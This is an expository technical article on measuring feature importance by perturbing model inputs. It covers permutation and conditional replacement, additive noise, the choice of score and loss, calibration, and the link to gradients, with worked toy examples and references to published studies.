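# Measuring feature importance by replacing inputs with noise, and the theory behind the scores

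## What a noise-based importance score is

Feature importance measures how much a predictive model relies on each of its inputs. In one family of measures, an analyst disturbs one input of a trained model with random noise, or swaps in another value, and records how far the prediction moves or how much worse it gets. If scrambling patients' ages makes a diagnostic model much less accurate, the model was relying on age. If nothing changes, the model probably wasn't using age, at least not in a way this disturbance can reveal. The analyst doesn't need to see inside the model, so the same procedure works for a decision tree, a neural network or a commercial system that returns only its answers. People use the scores to check what a model has learned and to shorten long lists of candidate inputs, as biologists do when they filter genomic data.

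### The procedure

A model here is a function f that takes inputs X1 to Xd and predicts a target Y, such as a price or a diagnosis. A feature is one input, or a group of inputs treated as one, such as a patch of an image or a sentence in a document. A loss function measures how far a prediction is from the true answer. For numerical targets, the usual loss is the squared difference between the two. For classification, it can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Held-out data are examples that the model did not see in training. They matter because a model can partly memorise its training examples, which makes its loss on them lower than its loss on new examples.

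With these in hand, the procedure is short:

1. Run the model on the held-out data and compute its average loss.
2. Choose one feature and disturb its value in every row of the data. Leave the other features and the true answers alone.
3. Run the same model on the disturbed rows, without retraining it.
4. Record the change in each row and average over the rows.
5. Repeat with fresh random values, average again, then restore the feature and go on to the next one.

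Merrick (2019), in *Randomized Ablation Feature Importance*, put the procedure into a formula. Write ℓ for the loss, E for an average over the whole population that the data come from, and Zi for a random draw from the values that feature i takes, independent of everything else in the row. The importance of feature i is then

E[ ℓ( f(X1, …, Zi, …, Xd), Y ) ] − E[ ℓ( f(X1, …, Xi, …, Xd), Y ) ].

The first term is the model's expected loss when feature i has a random value, and the second is its ordinary expected loss. Both are unknown population averages, so the analyst estimates them. With N rows and K random draws per row, the estimate is the plain average of N × K differences in loss.

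Suppose a model predicts a price of $300,000 for a house that sold for $280,000. The analyst replaces the floor area with that of another house, and the prediction drops to $270,000. The prediction change, the difference between the model's output on the original input and on the disturbed one, is $30,000. But the absolute error falls from $20,000 to $10,000, so the disturbance happened to make the model more accurate on this row. Over many rows such lucky improvements mostly average out, leaving the error increase, which is the rise in the model's average loss and, unlike the prediction change, requires the true answers to compute.

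Scores can also be local or global. A local score measures a feature's importance for one prediction, such as one patient's diagnosis, while a global score averages importance over a dataset. A feature can have a large local score and a small global one. In a model of drug reactions, for example, a rare allergy might be decisive for a few patients and irrelevant to everyone else.

"Noise" can refer to several operations, and distinguishing them requires three terms from probability. The joint distribution of the features describes how often each combination of values occurs. The marginal distribution of one feature describes how often each of its values occurs, regardless of the other features. Its conditional distribution describes how often each value occurs among cases where the other features have particular values. For example, the conditional distribution of adult height given shoe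 size, sex and arm span is much narrower than its marginal distribution.

Additive noise means adding a random amount to the feature's own value, so that a height of 180 cm becomes 183 or 176. Marginal replacement discards the value and draws a new one from the feature's marginal distribution. Analysts usually do this by shuffling the column, which keeps every height in the dataset but assigns the heights to rows in random order. Permutation importance is the increase in the model's error after this shuffling. Conditional replacement draws the new value from the feature's conditional distribution given the other features, so that a person with large shoes and long arms receives another plausible height for someone of that build. These three methods leave the model unchanged, whereas refitting means training a new model without the feature and comparing its error with that of the original.

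### Where the method came from

Before researchers measured feature importance by disturbing inputs, they tried to infer it from the model's structure, using methods that each worked for only one kind of model. *Variable importance in binary regression trees and forests* (Ishwaran, 2007) describes one approach for decision trees, which added up how much each feature's splits improved the fit. A popular approach for neural networks multiplied and summed the connection weights leading from an input to the output.

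Ecologists were among the first to measure input importance in neural networks by experiment. Scardi and Harding (1999), in *Developing an empirical model of phytoplankton primary production*, trained two networks on data from Chesapeake Bay, with 3 and 12 inputs and five hidden units each. Both beat the conventional empirical formulas, though only the larger network gave truly accurate outputs. The paper also reported a sensitivity analysis, and later reviewers credit it as a source of the perturbation method. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2022) describes this method as adding white noise (independent random amounts that average to zero) to one input while holding the others constant. The resulting change in error is that input's importance.

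In 2003 Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek, in *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables*, compared seven methods on a network that predicted the density of brown trout nests from habitat features. The perturbation method ranked the inputs well but lacked stability. They preferred a method based on partial derivatives, which gave the most complete results, and ranked the classical stepwise methods, which add or remove inputs and track the error, last. This evidence is thin because it comes from a single dataset and nobody knows the true importance of each habitat variable for trout. The comparison could therefore show which methods were informative or consistent, but not which were right.

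Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007), in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, got around that difficulty by simulating data with relationships they had chosen, some linear, some nonlinear and some with correlated inputs. They also randomised each input instead of adding a little noise to it. Their method recovered the correct order of importance on every dataset and did at least as well as a method based on connection weights.

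The best-known version had already appeared in Breiman (2001). *Random Forests* introduced a model in which many decision trees vote on the class. Each tree is trained on a random sample of the training data, drawn with replacement, which leaves out about a third of the examples. Breiman called these examples "out-of-bag" and used them to test the tree, so the analyst needs no separate test set. To score a feature, Breiman shuffled its values among each tree's out-of-bag examples and ran those examples down the tree. The trees that had not trained on a given example then voted on its class, and Breiman compared the winning class with the true one. The score was the percentage increase in the misclassification rate. Breiman described the shuffled feature as "noised up", and the word "noise" remained in use even though the procedure is marginal replacement and adds no noise to any value.

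In one example, Breiman trained a random forest of 1,000 trees to predict the party of each of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling vote 4 tripled the error, and shuffling any other vote had a much smaller effect. He then trained forests on vote 4 alone, and their test error was 4.3%, about the same as with all 16 votes (4.1% in an earlier experiment in the same paper).

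The two results measure different things. The 4.3% shows that vote 4 is enough by itself to separate the parties. The tripling shows how much one particular forest relied on vote 4 when it also had the other votes. If that forest misclassified about 4% of members with the data intact, it misclassified about 12% with vote 4 shuffled. A forest that used only vote 4 would have done far worse, because it would have been guessing after the shuffle, so this forest evidently relied a good deal on the other 15 votes too. Neither result gives the error of a forest trained without vote 4, which might well have been low. Breiman's other example, on diabetes data, shows this difference more clearly, because a feature with a high score there adds almost nothing to another one.

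Permutation importance became the most popular measure for forests within a few years, but its theory developed slowly. Ishwaran found Breiman's scheme too complex to analyse in detail and studied a simpler version. In that version, an example follows the tree normally until it reaches a split on the feature being measured, then goes left or right at random at that split and every later one.

The methods so far all gave global scores. In 2008, Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko applied the idea to single predictions. They defined a feature's contribution as the difference between the model's original prediction for one case and its average prediction over different values of that feature. This local score requires no true label.

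### Three choices

By 2020 there were dozens of such methods, many developed separately for images, tabular data or statistics. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, showed that 26 of them simulate removing features from a model and measure the effect, and that three choices fully define each method.

The first choice is how to remove a feature. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the analyst can set the feature to zero or another default value, average the prediction over replacements drawn from a marginal or conditional distribution, or train a separate model without the feature. The second choice is whether to measure a single prediction, the loss on that prediction, or the average loss over a dataset. The third is how to summarise the results. The simplest method is to take the difference when one feature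 is removed and all the others are kept. Another is to compute the Shapley value, which is a feature's average contribution over all orders in which features can be added. Exact Shapley values generally require the model's behaviour on every subset of features, which for 20 features means more than a million subsets, compared with 20 removals when features are removed one at a time.

Covert and colleagues' classification of six of the methods shows how the choices combine. Occlusion is a method for images. KernelSHAP and SAGE both compute Shapley values.

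| Method | Removal | Model behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Marginal replacement | Average loss | Remove one feature |
| Conditional permutation importance | Conditional replacement | Average loss | Remove one feature |
| Refitting | Separate model | Average loss | Remove one feature |
| Occlusion | Set to zero | One prediction | Remove one feature |
| KernelSHAP | Marginal replacement | One prediction | Shapley value |
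| SAGE | Conditional replacement | Average loss | Shapley value |

The first three rows differ only in the removal column. So when permutation importance and refitting disagree about a feature, as they often do, the reason is that they remove it differently, and both numbers may be correct. The choices in the table can also mostly be combined freely. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) combined them to build and compare more than 60 new methods in *Explaining by Removing*, the longer version of the same work.

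The framework of Covert and colleagues counts a feature as removed only if the model's output no longer depends at all on the feature's value, and additive noise does not meet this requirement. They argue that blurring part of an image does not fully remove it, since a large object such as a mountain is still visible afterwards. The same reasoning applies to the ecologists' white noise, because a height of 180 cm plus a few random centimetres is still informative about the original height. Additive noise therefore measures how sensitive a model is to small errors in a feature, not how much worse the model would perform without it.

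A smaller difference between the framework and Merrick's formula is the order of averaging. The framework averages the predictions over many replacement values and then computes the loss of that average. Merrick's formula computes the loss for each replacement value and then averages the losses. With squared error, Merrick's order never gives a smaller score and usually gives a larger one, because averaging the predictions first cancels some of their scatter. Two programs can therefore report different "permutation importance" scores for the same model solely because they average in a different order.

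The sections below follow these three choices. The next section covers which behaviour to observe, and the three after it cover ways of disturbing a feature. The section after those explains how removing one feature relates to Shapley values.

### A small model with known answers

On real data nobody knows the correct scores, which was the trouble with the trout. A small artificial example avoids this, and it recurs through the later sections. The target is

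Y = 2X1 + X2 + e,

where X1, X2 and X3 are features with standard normal distributions (bell-shaped, with mean 0 and variance 1) and e is random error with mean zero, independent of all three. X1 and X3 have a correlation of 0.8. X2 is independent of both. The model is f = 2X1 + X2, which ignores X3. For a concrete picture, let Y be the growth of algae in an estuary, X1 the water temperature, X2 the nutrient level and X3 the air temperature. Warm air tends to come with warm water, but in this toy world the algae respond only to the water.

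No model could do better than this one, since its only error is e. Anything odd in a score must therefore come from the scoring method or the correlation, not from a badly fitted model. The model is unrealistic, however, in how well it handles improbable inputs. On a day with very warm air, when X3 = 2, X1 has mean 1.6 and standard deviation 0.6. A value of X1 = −1 is ordinary overall, but on such a day it is more than four standard deviations below the mean. Marginal replacement produces pairs like this one. The formula 2X1 + X2 remains correct for them, but a model trained on real data has had no similar training examples and could predict almost anything.

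Most people would score X1 above X2, but how far above is less clear. Comparing coefficients gives a ratio of two to one. Comparing variance or squared error gives four to one, since doubling a coefficient quadruples the variance it contributes. Someone who cares about what information the data would lose without X1 might give X1 a lower score, because X3 could partly replace it.

The score for X3, air temperature, is harder to decide. The model never uses it, which is a reason to score it exactly zero. But air temperature does help predict algae when it is the only measurement available, so someone asking which variables are related to Y would expect X3 to score well above zero, perhaps even above X2. Someone asking what X3 adds once water temperature is available would again expect zero, because it adds nothing.

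## Choosing which change to measure

After the analyst replaces a feature with noise, each row of data has two model outputs, one from before the change and one from after. The analyst can turn that pair into a score in several ways, and the choice can change which feature ranks as most important.

Here f is the model's original output and f′ is its output on the disturbed input. For a classifier, which gives a probability for each class, p and p′ are the probabilities of one chosen class before and after the disturbance. L and L′ are the model's average loss before and after.

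| Measure | Formula | Question | Needs true labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed difference | f − f′ | Does this value push the prediction up or down, and how far? | No |
| Squared difference | (f − f′)² | How far does the prediction move, in either direction? | No |
| Log-probability difference | log₂ p − log₂ p′ | By what factor does the class's probability fall? | No |
| Log-odds difference | log₂[p/(1 − p)] − log₂[p′/(1 − p′)] | By what factor do the odds of the class fall? | No |
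| Error increase | L′ − L | How much worse do the predictions get? | Yes |
| Error ratio | L′ / L | How many times larger does the error get? | Yes |

Measures that need no labels can be used on cases whose outcomes are not yet known, such as this week's loan applications. Covert and colleagues also catalogue a hybrid that needs no labels. It uses a loss function to compare the disturbed output with the model's original output instead of the true outcome. With squared loss, the hybrid is the squared difference between the two outputs.

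In the three-feature example, shuffling X1 changes the prediction by 2(X1 − X1′), where X1′ is the shuffled value. The difference between two independent standard normal values has variance 2, so the mean squared change in the prediction is 4 × 2 = 8. For X2 it is 2, and for X3 it is 0. The error increases are also 8, 2 and 0, because this model's only error is e, which is independent of the features.

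The error ratio depends on how noisy the target is. For the same model, the ratios are 9, 3 and 1 if e has variance 1, but 3, 1.5 and 1 if e has variance 4. Within one model, using the ratio never changes the ranking of the features, since every L′ is divided by the same L. Ratios can mislead when comparing models, because an increase in error from 0.1% to 0.3% gives the same ratio as an increase from 10% to 30%.

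### Probabilities and odds

For classifiers, the choice of measure can change how features rank. For example, in a model that chooses between two classes, removing one feature might lower the probability of a class from 0.99 to 0.90, while removing a different feature in another case might lower it from 0.55 to 0.46.

| Measure | 0.99 to 0.90 | 0.55 to 0.46 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.09 | 0.09 |
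| Log₂ probability | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Log₂ odds | 3.46 | 0.52 |
| Does the predicted class change? | No | Yes |

A drop from 0.99 to 0.90 and a drop from 0.55 to 0.46 are the same size in raw probability. Log probability ranks the second drop higher, because 0.09 is a larger share of 0.55 than of 0.99. Log-odds rank the first higher, because it divides the odds by 11, from 99 to 1 down to 9 to 1, while the second divides them by only 1.4. (With natural logarithms, the log-odds differences are 2.40 and 0.36.) An analyst who cares only about the final decision would prefer log probability here, since only the second drop changes the decision. But if the class is "safe to discharge", the first drop raises the chance of a mistake from 1% to 10%, and only log-odds rank that drop as the larger one.

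Log-odds can also be read as evidence. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) gives a formula in which the log-odds of a class given the inputs equal its base log-odds plus the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable the inputs are in that class than outside it. This sum separates the base rate of the class from what the inputs contribute.

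*Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) uses the log-odds difference to score image patches. A positive score means the patch supports the class, and a negative score means the network's confidence in the class rises without it. In a photograph that a network labelled "cockatoo", the bird's face had positive scores and parts of its body had negative ones, probably because those parts supported the network's second choice, "white wolf".

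The logarithm of a probability is undefined at 0, and log-odds are also undefined at 1. Zintgraf and colleagues avoided this by replacing each probability p with (pN + 1)/(N + K), where N is the number of training examples and K is the number of classes. The correction also limits the scores. With 1,000 examples and two classes, a probability of 1 becomes 1001/1002, so the log-odds can't exceed about 10 bits, where each bit doubles the odds.

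An analyst can also choose whether to measure the change in a class's raw score or in its probability. Most neural classifiers compute a raw score for each class and then apply a function called softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A class's probability can therefore fall because its own score fell or because another class's score rose. Zintgraf and colleagues compared the two measures on a picture of an elephant, for which the network's top three classes were all kinds of elephant. The three maps of important patches looked alike when based on raw scores but differed when based on probabilities, and the ears turned out to distinguish the kinds. Raw scores are therefore more useful for explaining why the network classified the picture as an elephant, and probabilities for explaining why it chose one kind over another.

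### The argument for log probabilities

In *PredDiff*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021) argue for log probabilities. They require that when two features contribute separately to a prediction, removing both changes it by the sum of the changes from removing each alone. For a classifier, they take "separately" to mean that the two features are independent given the class and the remaining features. Under Bayes' rule, the features' contributions then multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. They conclude that log probability meets the requirement, unlike raw probability and log-odds, the other two popular measures.

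This depends on how we remove the features. Suppose, for example, that half of all patients have a disease, and that each of two symptoms occurs in 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, independently within each group. A patient with both symptoms has a 0.94 probability of being ill. If we know that the patient has one symptom but don't know about the other, the probability is 0.80. If we don't know about either, it is 0.50.

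| Measure | Remove one symptom | Remove both | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Log₂ probability | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Log₂ odds | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Log-odds pass the test exactly and log probability fails it. The 0.44 bits arise because the symptoms tend to occur together: 34% of patients have both, against the 25% to expect if the symptoms were independent overall. Blücher and colleagues derive this leftover term themselves and propose to eliminate it by drawing the replacement values of the two features independently. In the example that reduces the leftover to 0.14 bits, while log-odds now leave −1.27. (Raw probability leaves nothing, but only because the numbers in the example are symmetrical.)

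The log-probability leftover vanishes completely only if the features are independent in the data as well as in the sampling. With two classes, two features that are independent both within each class and overall can't both be informative about the class. So the requirement isn't a general reason to choose log probability, and for two classes with conditional replacement it is a reason to choose log-odds. With three or more classes, log-odds lose this advantage because "every other class" is a mixture in which the features are no longer independent.

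A simpler reason to use log probability is its connection to cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers are trained to minimise. If the chosen class is the true one, the log-probability difference is the increase in cross-entropy loss for that row. Averaging it over a labelled dataset gives the average increase in the model's error.

### Why calibration matters

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of all the cases it assigns a probability of 0.8, 80% should belong to the class. To remove a feature, Blücher and colleagues average the model's outputs over replacement values and treat the result as the probability of the class given the remaining features. They require calibration because this is valid only if the outputs are real probabilities. An overconfident model might output 0.99 where it is right 90% of the time, and in log-odds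 this error is as large as the first drop in the table of probabilities above.

The proposed remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all raw class scores by one constant before softmax. The analyst chooses the constant using held-out data. The scaling changes the model's confidence but not which class ranks first.

However, a model that is calibrated on ordinary inputs may not be calibrated on disturbed ones. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) disturbed more and more of the input and measured how far classifiers' probabilities were from the observed frequencies, using a calibration error that is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model. When they set parts of the image to zero, the worst error was 0.262 for a vision transformer and 0.418 for ResNet50. Ordinary temperature scaling raised the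 transformer's worst error to 0.306 and lowered ResNet50's to 0.181. Fitting a separate temperature for each level of disturbance reduced them to 0.008 and 0.013.

Decker and colleagues also prove a result that explains why this affects importance scores. With cross-entropy loss, the predictive power of a set of features is the information that the model's output carries about the target, minus the calibration error, plus a constant that depends on the baseline. Subtracting the predictive power without a feature from the predictive power with it gives

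error increase = information lost + growth in calibration error.

A feature can therefore get a high score partly because the model becomes badly overconfident on the disturbed inputs. That part of the score has little to do with the information the feature gives the model.

To test whether recalibration improved the scores, Decker and colleagues ranked features with and without it, removed the top-ranked ones and trained new models. On an electricity dataset, removing the top three features raised the loss by 33% with the recalibrated ranking and by 24% with the uncalibrated one. This is good evidence that the features ranked highest after recalibration are more useful, but weaker evidence about what the original model relied on, since retraining produces a different model.

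### When predictions move but errors do not

Prediction change and error increase agree in the three-feature example because the model there is as good as possible. They disagree when a model has learned something false. Suppose the target is Y = X1 + e and the model is f = X1 + 0.5X4, where X4 is noise with variance 1, independent of everything else. The model has overfitted. X4 happened to correlate with the errors in a small training sample, so the model learned a coefficient of 0.5 for X4 when the correct coefficient is 0.

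Shuffling X4 changes each prediction by 0.5(X4 − X4′), and the mean square of this change is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. But on new data the average squared error is the variance of e plus 0.25 both before and after the shuffle, because the shuffle replaces one irrelevant number with another.

With squared loss, a short calculation relates the two measures for any model:

error increase = mean of (f − f′)² + 2 × mean of (Y − f)(f − f′).

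The second term is zero if the model's errors are unrelated to the change in its predictions, as in the three-feature example. For X4 it is −0.5, which cancels the prediction change. It is positive for the model f = 0.5X1, which underweights X1 for the same target. Shuffling X1 then gives a prediction change of 0.5 but an error increase of 1.0. For a linear model with independent features of variance 1, shuffling a feature with model coefficient b and true coefficient β gives a prediction change of 2b² and an error increase of 2bβ.

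Prediction change is the right measure for auditing the model. If X4 were an applicant's reference number in a lending model, it would typically move credit scores by about 0.7 (the square root of 0.5). Applicants would have good reason to object, but the error increase would be zero and so would not reveal the problem.

Error increase is the better measure for a claim about the data, such as "this gene helps predict the disease", because prediction change would imply that X4 has predictive value it doesn't have. But error increase reflects only the information this model uses, which is why X3 scores zero in the three-feature example.

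### Training or held-out data

The error increase for X4 was zero on new data, but it is not zero on the training data. Suppose the model's coefficient of 0.5 for X4 came from least squares on a sample where X4 had variance 1 and no correlation with X1. X4 must then have had a covariance of 0.5 with e in that sample. The training error is therefore 0.25 below the variance of e, and shuffling X4 raises it to 0.25 above that variance. The error increase is 0.5, the same as the prediction change, and an analyst who looked only at the training data would conclude that X4 was a useful predictor.

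Lee, Sood and Craven (2018), in *Understanding Learned Models by Identifying Important Features at the Right Resolution*, used held-out examples for this reason, so that their scores would reflect a real effect on predictive accuracy. They also point out that if disturbing a feature lowers the loss, the model has overfitted to it. Shuffling won't reveal this for X4, because the shuffled values do as much harm as the original ones. Setting X4 to its mean of zero does reveal it:

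| Disturbance of X4 | Mean squared prediction change | Error increase, training data | Error increase, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Set to the mean | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Training data are still useful for comparison. If a feature has a high error increase on the training data and none on held-out data, the model has used it to memorise examples. The choice between training and held-out data matters much less for prediction change, which doesn't involve the labels and is 0.5 for a shuffled X4 on both.

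### Choosing the error metric

The size of an error increase also depends on the loss function. Suppose a model predicts 100 cases perfectly. Disturbing one feature shifts every prediction by 1, and disturbing another shifts a single prediction by 50. The first feature scores 1 and the second 0.5 with mean absolute error, but they score 1 and 25 with mean squared error. Squared error suits problems where one large mistake is worse than many small ones, such as estimating the load on a bridge.

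Many programs report the square root of the average squared error. Taking the root can't change the ranking of features within one model, but it does change the proportions between their scores. In the three-feature example with e of variance 1, the increases for X1 and X2 go from 8 and 2 to 2.00 and 0.73, so X1's score is 2.7 times X2's instead of four times.

The obvious metric for classification is the number of wrong answers, which Breiman used in 2001. According to SAS's *The HPFOREST Procedure*, the manual for a commercial random forest program, Breiman and Adele Cutler withdrew this metric two years later because it was too volatile with many features. They recommended the margin instead, the probability of the true class minus the highest probability among the other classes.

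Minitab's *Methods and formulas for the model summary in Random Forests® Classification* gives an example in which 87 of 100 trees vote for the true class A, 9 for B and 4 for C. The margin is 0.87 − 0.09 = 0.78. If shuffling a feature changes the votes to 60, 30 and 10, the margin drops to 0.30, but A still wins, so the count of wrong answers stays the same. When a forest has hundreds of features that each have a small effect, most shuffles change few or no final answers, so the count of wrong answers depends on a handful of borderline cases.

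Another way to get a finer score is to count errors tree by tree. Lecture slides from CUSO, a network of universities in western Switzerland, illustrate this for a single case, using only the trees that did not train on it. In the example, 10% of those trees misclassify the case. Shuffling one feature raises this to 11% and shuffling another raises it to 35%, so the two features' local scores are 1 and 25 percentage points.

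### Averaging local scores

A signed difference is informative for one prediction but can average to zero over many. In the three-feature example, on a day when the water temperature X1 is 1, one standard deviation above normal, the signed difference averaged over many replacement values is 2, so the warm water raised the predicted growth by 2. On a day when X1 is −1, the averaged difference is −2. These scores average to zero over the whole dataset, so by this measure water temperature would be as unimportant as air temperature, which the model ignores.

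Taking the absolute value or square of each difference before averaging over rows fixes this. Absolute differences for single replacements average 2.26 for X1 and 1.13 for X2, a ratio of two to one, while squared differences average 8 and 2. If the analyst averages the predictions over many replacements in each row before squaring the difference, the squared scores halve to 4 and 1.

Some methods set negative differences to zero instead. *Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks* (Seo, Oh and Oh, 2018) does this in its maps of important image regions, which makes the maps cleaner. However, doing so discards all evidence against a class, such as the cockatoo's wolf-like body. It also gives a positive average score to a feature that only moves the prediction up and down at random.

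By contrast, an analyst should keep the signs when averaging changes in loss. X4 carries no information about the target, so shuffling it on new data raises the error on some rows and lowers it on others, and these changes cancel. Taking absolute values before averaging would make a useless feature look important.

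## Adding small noise, and the link to gradients

Instead of replacing a feature's value, as shuffling does, an analyst can add a little noise to it and see how sensitive the model is to small errors. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a standard deviation σ for the noise, usually a fraction of the feature's own standard deviation.
2. For every row, draw a random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and add it to the feature.
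3. Run the model on the disturbed rows and square each prediction change.
4. Average the squares over the rows and over several fresh draws.

In the three-feature example with σ = 0.5, adding noise ε to X1 changes the prediction by 2ε, whose mean square is 4 × 0.25 = 1. The scores for X2 and X3 are 0.25 and 0. Shuffling gave 8, 2 and 0, which are in the same proportions, as they must be for a linear model whose features have equal variance. But additive noise makes the model extrapolate less, because the noisy rows look more like real data than the shuffled ones do. In the real data, the root-mean-square gap between the water temperature X1 and its expected value given the air temperature X3 is 0.6. Noise widens this gap to 0.78 and shuffling to 1.28.

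The ecologists who introduced the method measured the increase in error rather than the change in prediction. Franceschini, Gandola and colleagues (2018), in *Cascaded neural networks improving fish species prediction accuracy*, applied it to a network that predicts whether a small freshwater fish, *Leucos aula*, lives at a river site in north-eastern Italy. They rescaled the inputs to between 0 and 1, added noise between −0.3 and 0.3 to one input at a time, and recorded the percentage rise in mean squared error. The two most influential inputs were the predicted probabilities of finding two other fish species at the site.

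With additive noise, though, an error increase is not evidence that a feature helps to predict the target. Take the overfitted model from the previous section, f = X1 + 0.5X4, where X4 is irrelevant to the target. Shuffling X4 left the error on new data unchanged. Adding noise with σ = 0.5 to X4 raises the error by 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, which equals the mean squared prediction change, because the noise adds to the error X4 already causes instead of replacing it. Franceschini and colleagues have better evidence that the other species are informative. Including them raised the network's agreement with field records from 0.627 to 0.765 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

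### Why small noise measures the gradient

The partial derivative of a model with respect to a feature is the slope of the prediction as that feature changes and the others stay fixed. The gradient is the list of all these slopes at one input. Write s for the slope and c for the curvature (the second derivative). For a smooth model, a Taylor expansion gives the prediction change from a small amount of noise:

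f(x + ε) − f(x) ≈ sε + ½cε².

Squaring this gives s²ε² plus terms in ε³ and ε⁴. The mean of ε² is σ². For normally distributed noise the mean of ε³ is zero and the mean of ε⁴ is 3σ⁴, so

mean squared prediction change ≈ σ²s² + terms of order σ⁴.

If σ is small, the σ⁴ terms are negligible and the score is the noise variance times the squared slope. Averaging over the dataset turns s² into the mean squared slope. Pizarroso and colleagues use the square root of that mean as a global score for neural networks, which they compute directly from derivatives without adding any noise. They also report the mean and standard deviation of the slopes, which help to interpret it. For f = x² with a standard normal feature, the slopes have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, so the feature matters but pushes the prediction up in some cases and down in others. (The mean squared slope also gives an upper bound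 on the total index, a variance-based score that the next section introduces.)

The approximation can fail badly when σ isn't small relative to the distance over which the curve's slope changes. For f = x², the prediction changes by exactly 2xε + ε², which has a mean square of 4x²σ² + 3σ⁴. At x = 0 the slope is zero, so the approximation gives a score of zero, but the true score is 3σ⁴, or 0.19 at σ = 0.5. The table compares the approximation with the true score for this and three other one-feature models, all at x = 0 and σ = 0.5.

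| Model | Slope at 0 | σ² × slope² | True noise score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| x² | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| x + 0.1 sin(50x) | 6 | 9 | 0.26 |
| 0 if x < 0.3, otherwise 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |

The third model is a straight line with tiny ripples. At x = 0 a ripple makes the slope 6, but the ripple lasts only a few hundredths of a unit, and over longer distances the model rises by about 1 per unit. The last model is a decision tree with one split. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the split, so a gradient would give the feature no importance. A smooth neural network can behave similarly. If it already gives one answer a probability near 1, a small change in an important feature barely moves the output, although removing that feature might change the answer completely.

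### Choosing the noise level and the scale

The noise level determines how far from the original input the model is tested. For the decision tree in the table, noise with σ = 0.1 crosses the split about once in 700 draws, giving a score of 0.001. At σ = 0.5, it crosses in 27% of draws. Both scores are correct, and the choice of σ depends on what the analyst wants to know. An analyst who wants to know whether a cheap thermometer would spoil the predictions should use the thermometer's error as σ. For measuring how much the model responds to ordinary differences between cases, a σ closer to the feature's standard deviation makes more sense.

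If there is no natural choice of noise level, the analyst can try several and see whether the ranking holds. *The role of artificial intelligence in developing a banking risk index* does this with financial ratios, and says the crucial choices are the range of noise levels and the measure of output change. It prefers noise to partial derivatives partly because derivatives don't work for networks with non-differentiable activation functions.

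The features also need a common scale. Suppose water temperature in the three-feature example has a standard deviation of 4 °C and the analyst leaves it in degrees. The model's coefficient is then 0.5 per degree, and noise of 0.5 °C gives a score of 0.0625. Nutrients, still in standard units, score 0.25, so they appear four times as important as water temperature instead of a quarter as important. Derivatives have the same problem, which is why Pizarroso and colleagues tell users to normalise the inputs first.

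Published studies have used at least three scales:

- **The feature's standard deviation.** *The artificial neural network approach based on uniform design*, a study of how to feed bacteria that produce an antifungal compound, drew 30 random amounts within one standard deviation of each input.
- **The feature's range.** Franceschini and colleagues' noise of ±0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale works out at about ±1.1 units of pH, which is large but possible. For the area that drains into the river, which ranged from 0.34 to 3,274 km², it comes to ±982 km². The median site had about 20 km², so the noise often made the area negative.
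- **The feature's current value.** de Oña and Garrido (2014), in *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models*, changed each input by 10%, 20% and so on up to 50% of its value. Their data were bus passengers' ratings of the service in Granada, from 0 to 10. A rating of 10 could move by 5 points on this scheme, while a rating of 0 could never move.

The standard deviation is usually the safest of these, because one extreme value can stretch the range and a percentage depends on where the scale's zero is.

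de Oña and Garrido also trained 50 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and scored the inputs of each. With the noise method, the frequency of buses always scored above 55% of the maximum and cleanliness always below 20%. With partial derivatives, an input could score anywhere from 0% to 100%. This fits the example of the ripples, since networks with similar predictions can have very different slopes at a point. But the other inputs' scores varied widely under every method, and de Oña and Garrido recommend averaging over many networks.

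Additive noise did less well in an early simulation. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, tested the methods from the trout study by Gevrey and colleagues on simulated data with known relationships. They added a version of the connection-weight method, which sums the products of the weights along every path from an input to the output. Its rankings had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ones. The other methods, which included additive noise and partial derivatives, averaged between 0.28 and 0.74, and at best identified the few most important inputs.

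The winning score, based on connection weights, is closely related to a gradient. In a network with one hidden layer, the partial derivative is the same sum of products, with each product also multiplied by the slopes of the activation functions at the current input. Leaving out those slopes makes the score the same for every input, which probably helps when the true relationships are simple. But the resulting score is tied to one type of network and doesn't account for whether a hidden unit is active on real data. Olden and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that additive noise can rank features poorly, but weak evidence that connection weights would do better on a complicated model.

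### Averaging the model over noise

Squaring the prediction changes discards their direction. An analyst who wants to keep it can instead look at the slope of a smoothed model. Let g(x) be the average of f(x + ε) over normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Then

slope of g at x = E[ ε × f(x + ε) ] / σ².

The slope of the noise-averaged model is the expected product of the noise and the output, divided by the noise variance. If positive noise tends to come with high outputs and negative noise with low ones, the product is positive on average, and so is the slope.

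To derive this, let u = x + ε be the disturbed input. The smoothed model g(x) is the average of f(u) weighted by the normal density p(u − x). Moving x changes only these weights. Since p(t) is proportional to exp(−t²/2σ²), the derivative of p(u − x) with respect to x is p(u − x) × (u − x)/σ². Because u − x = ε, the slope of g is the average of f(x + ε) × ε/σ².

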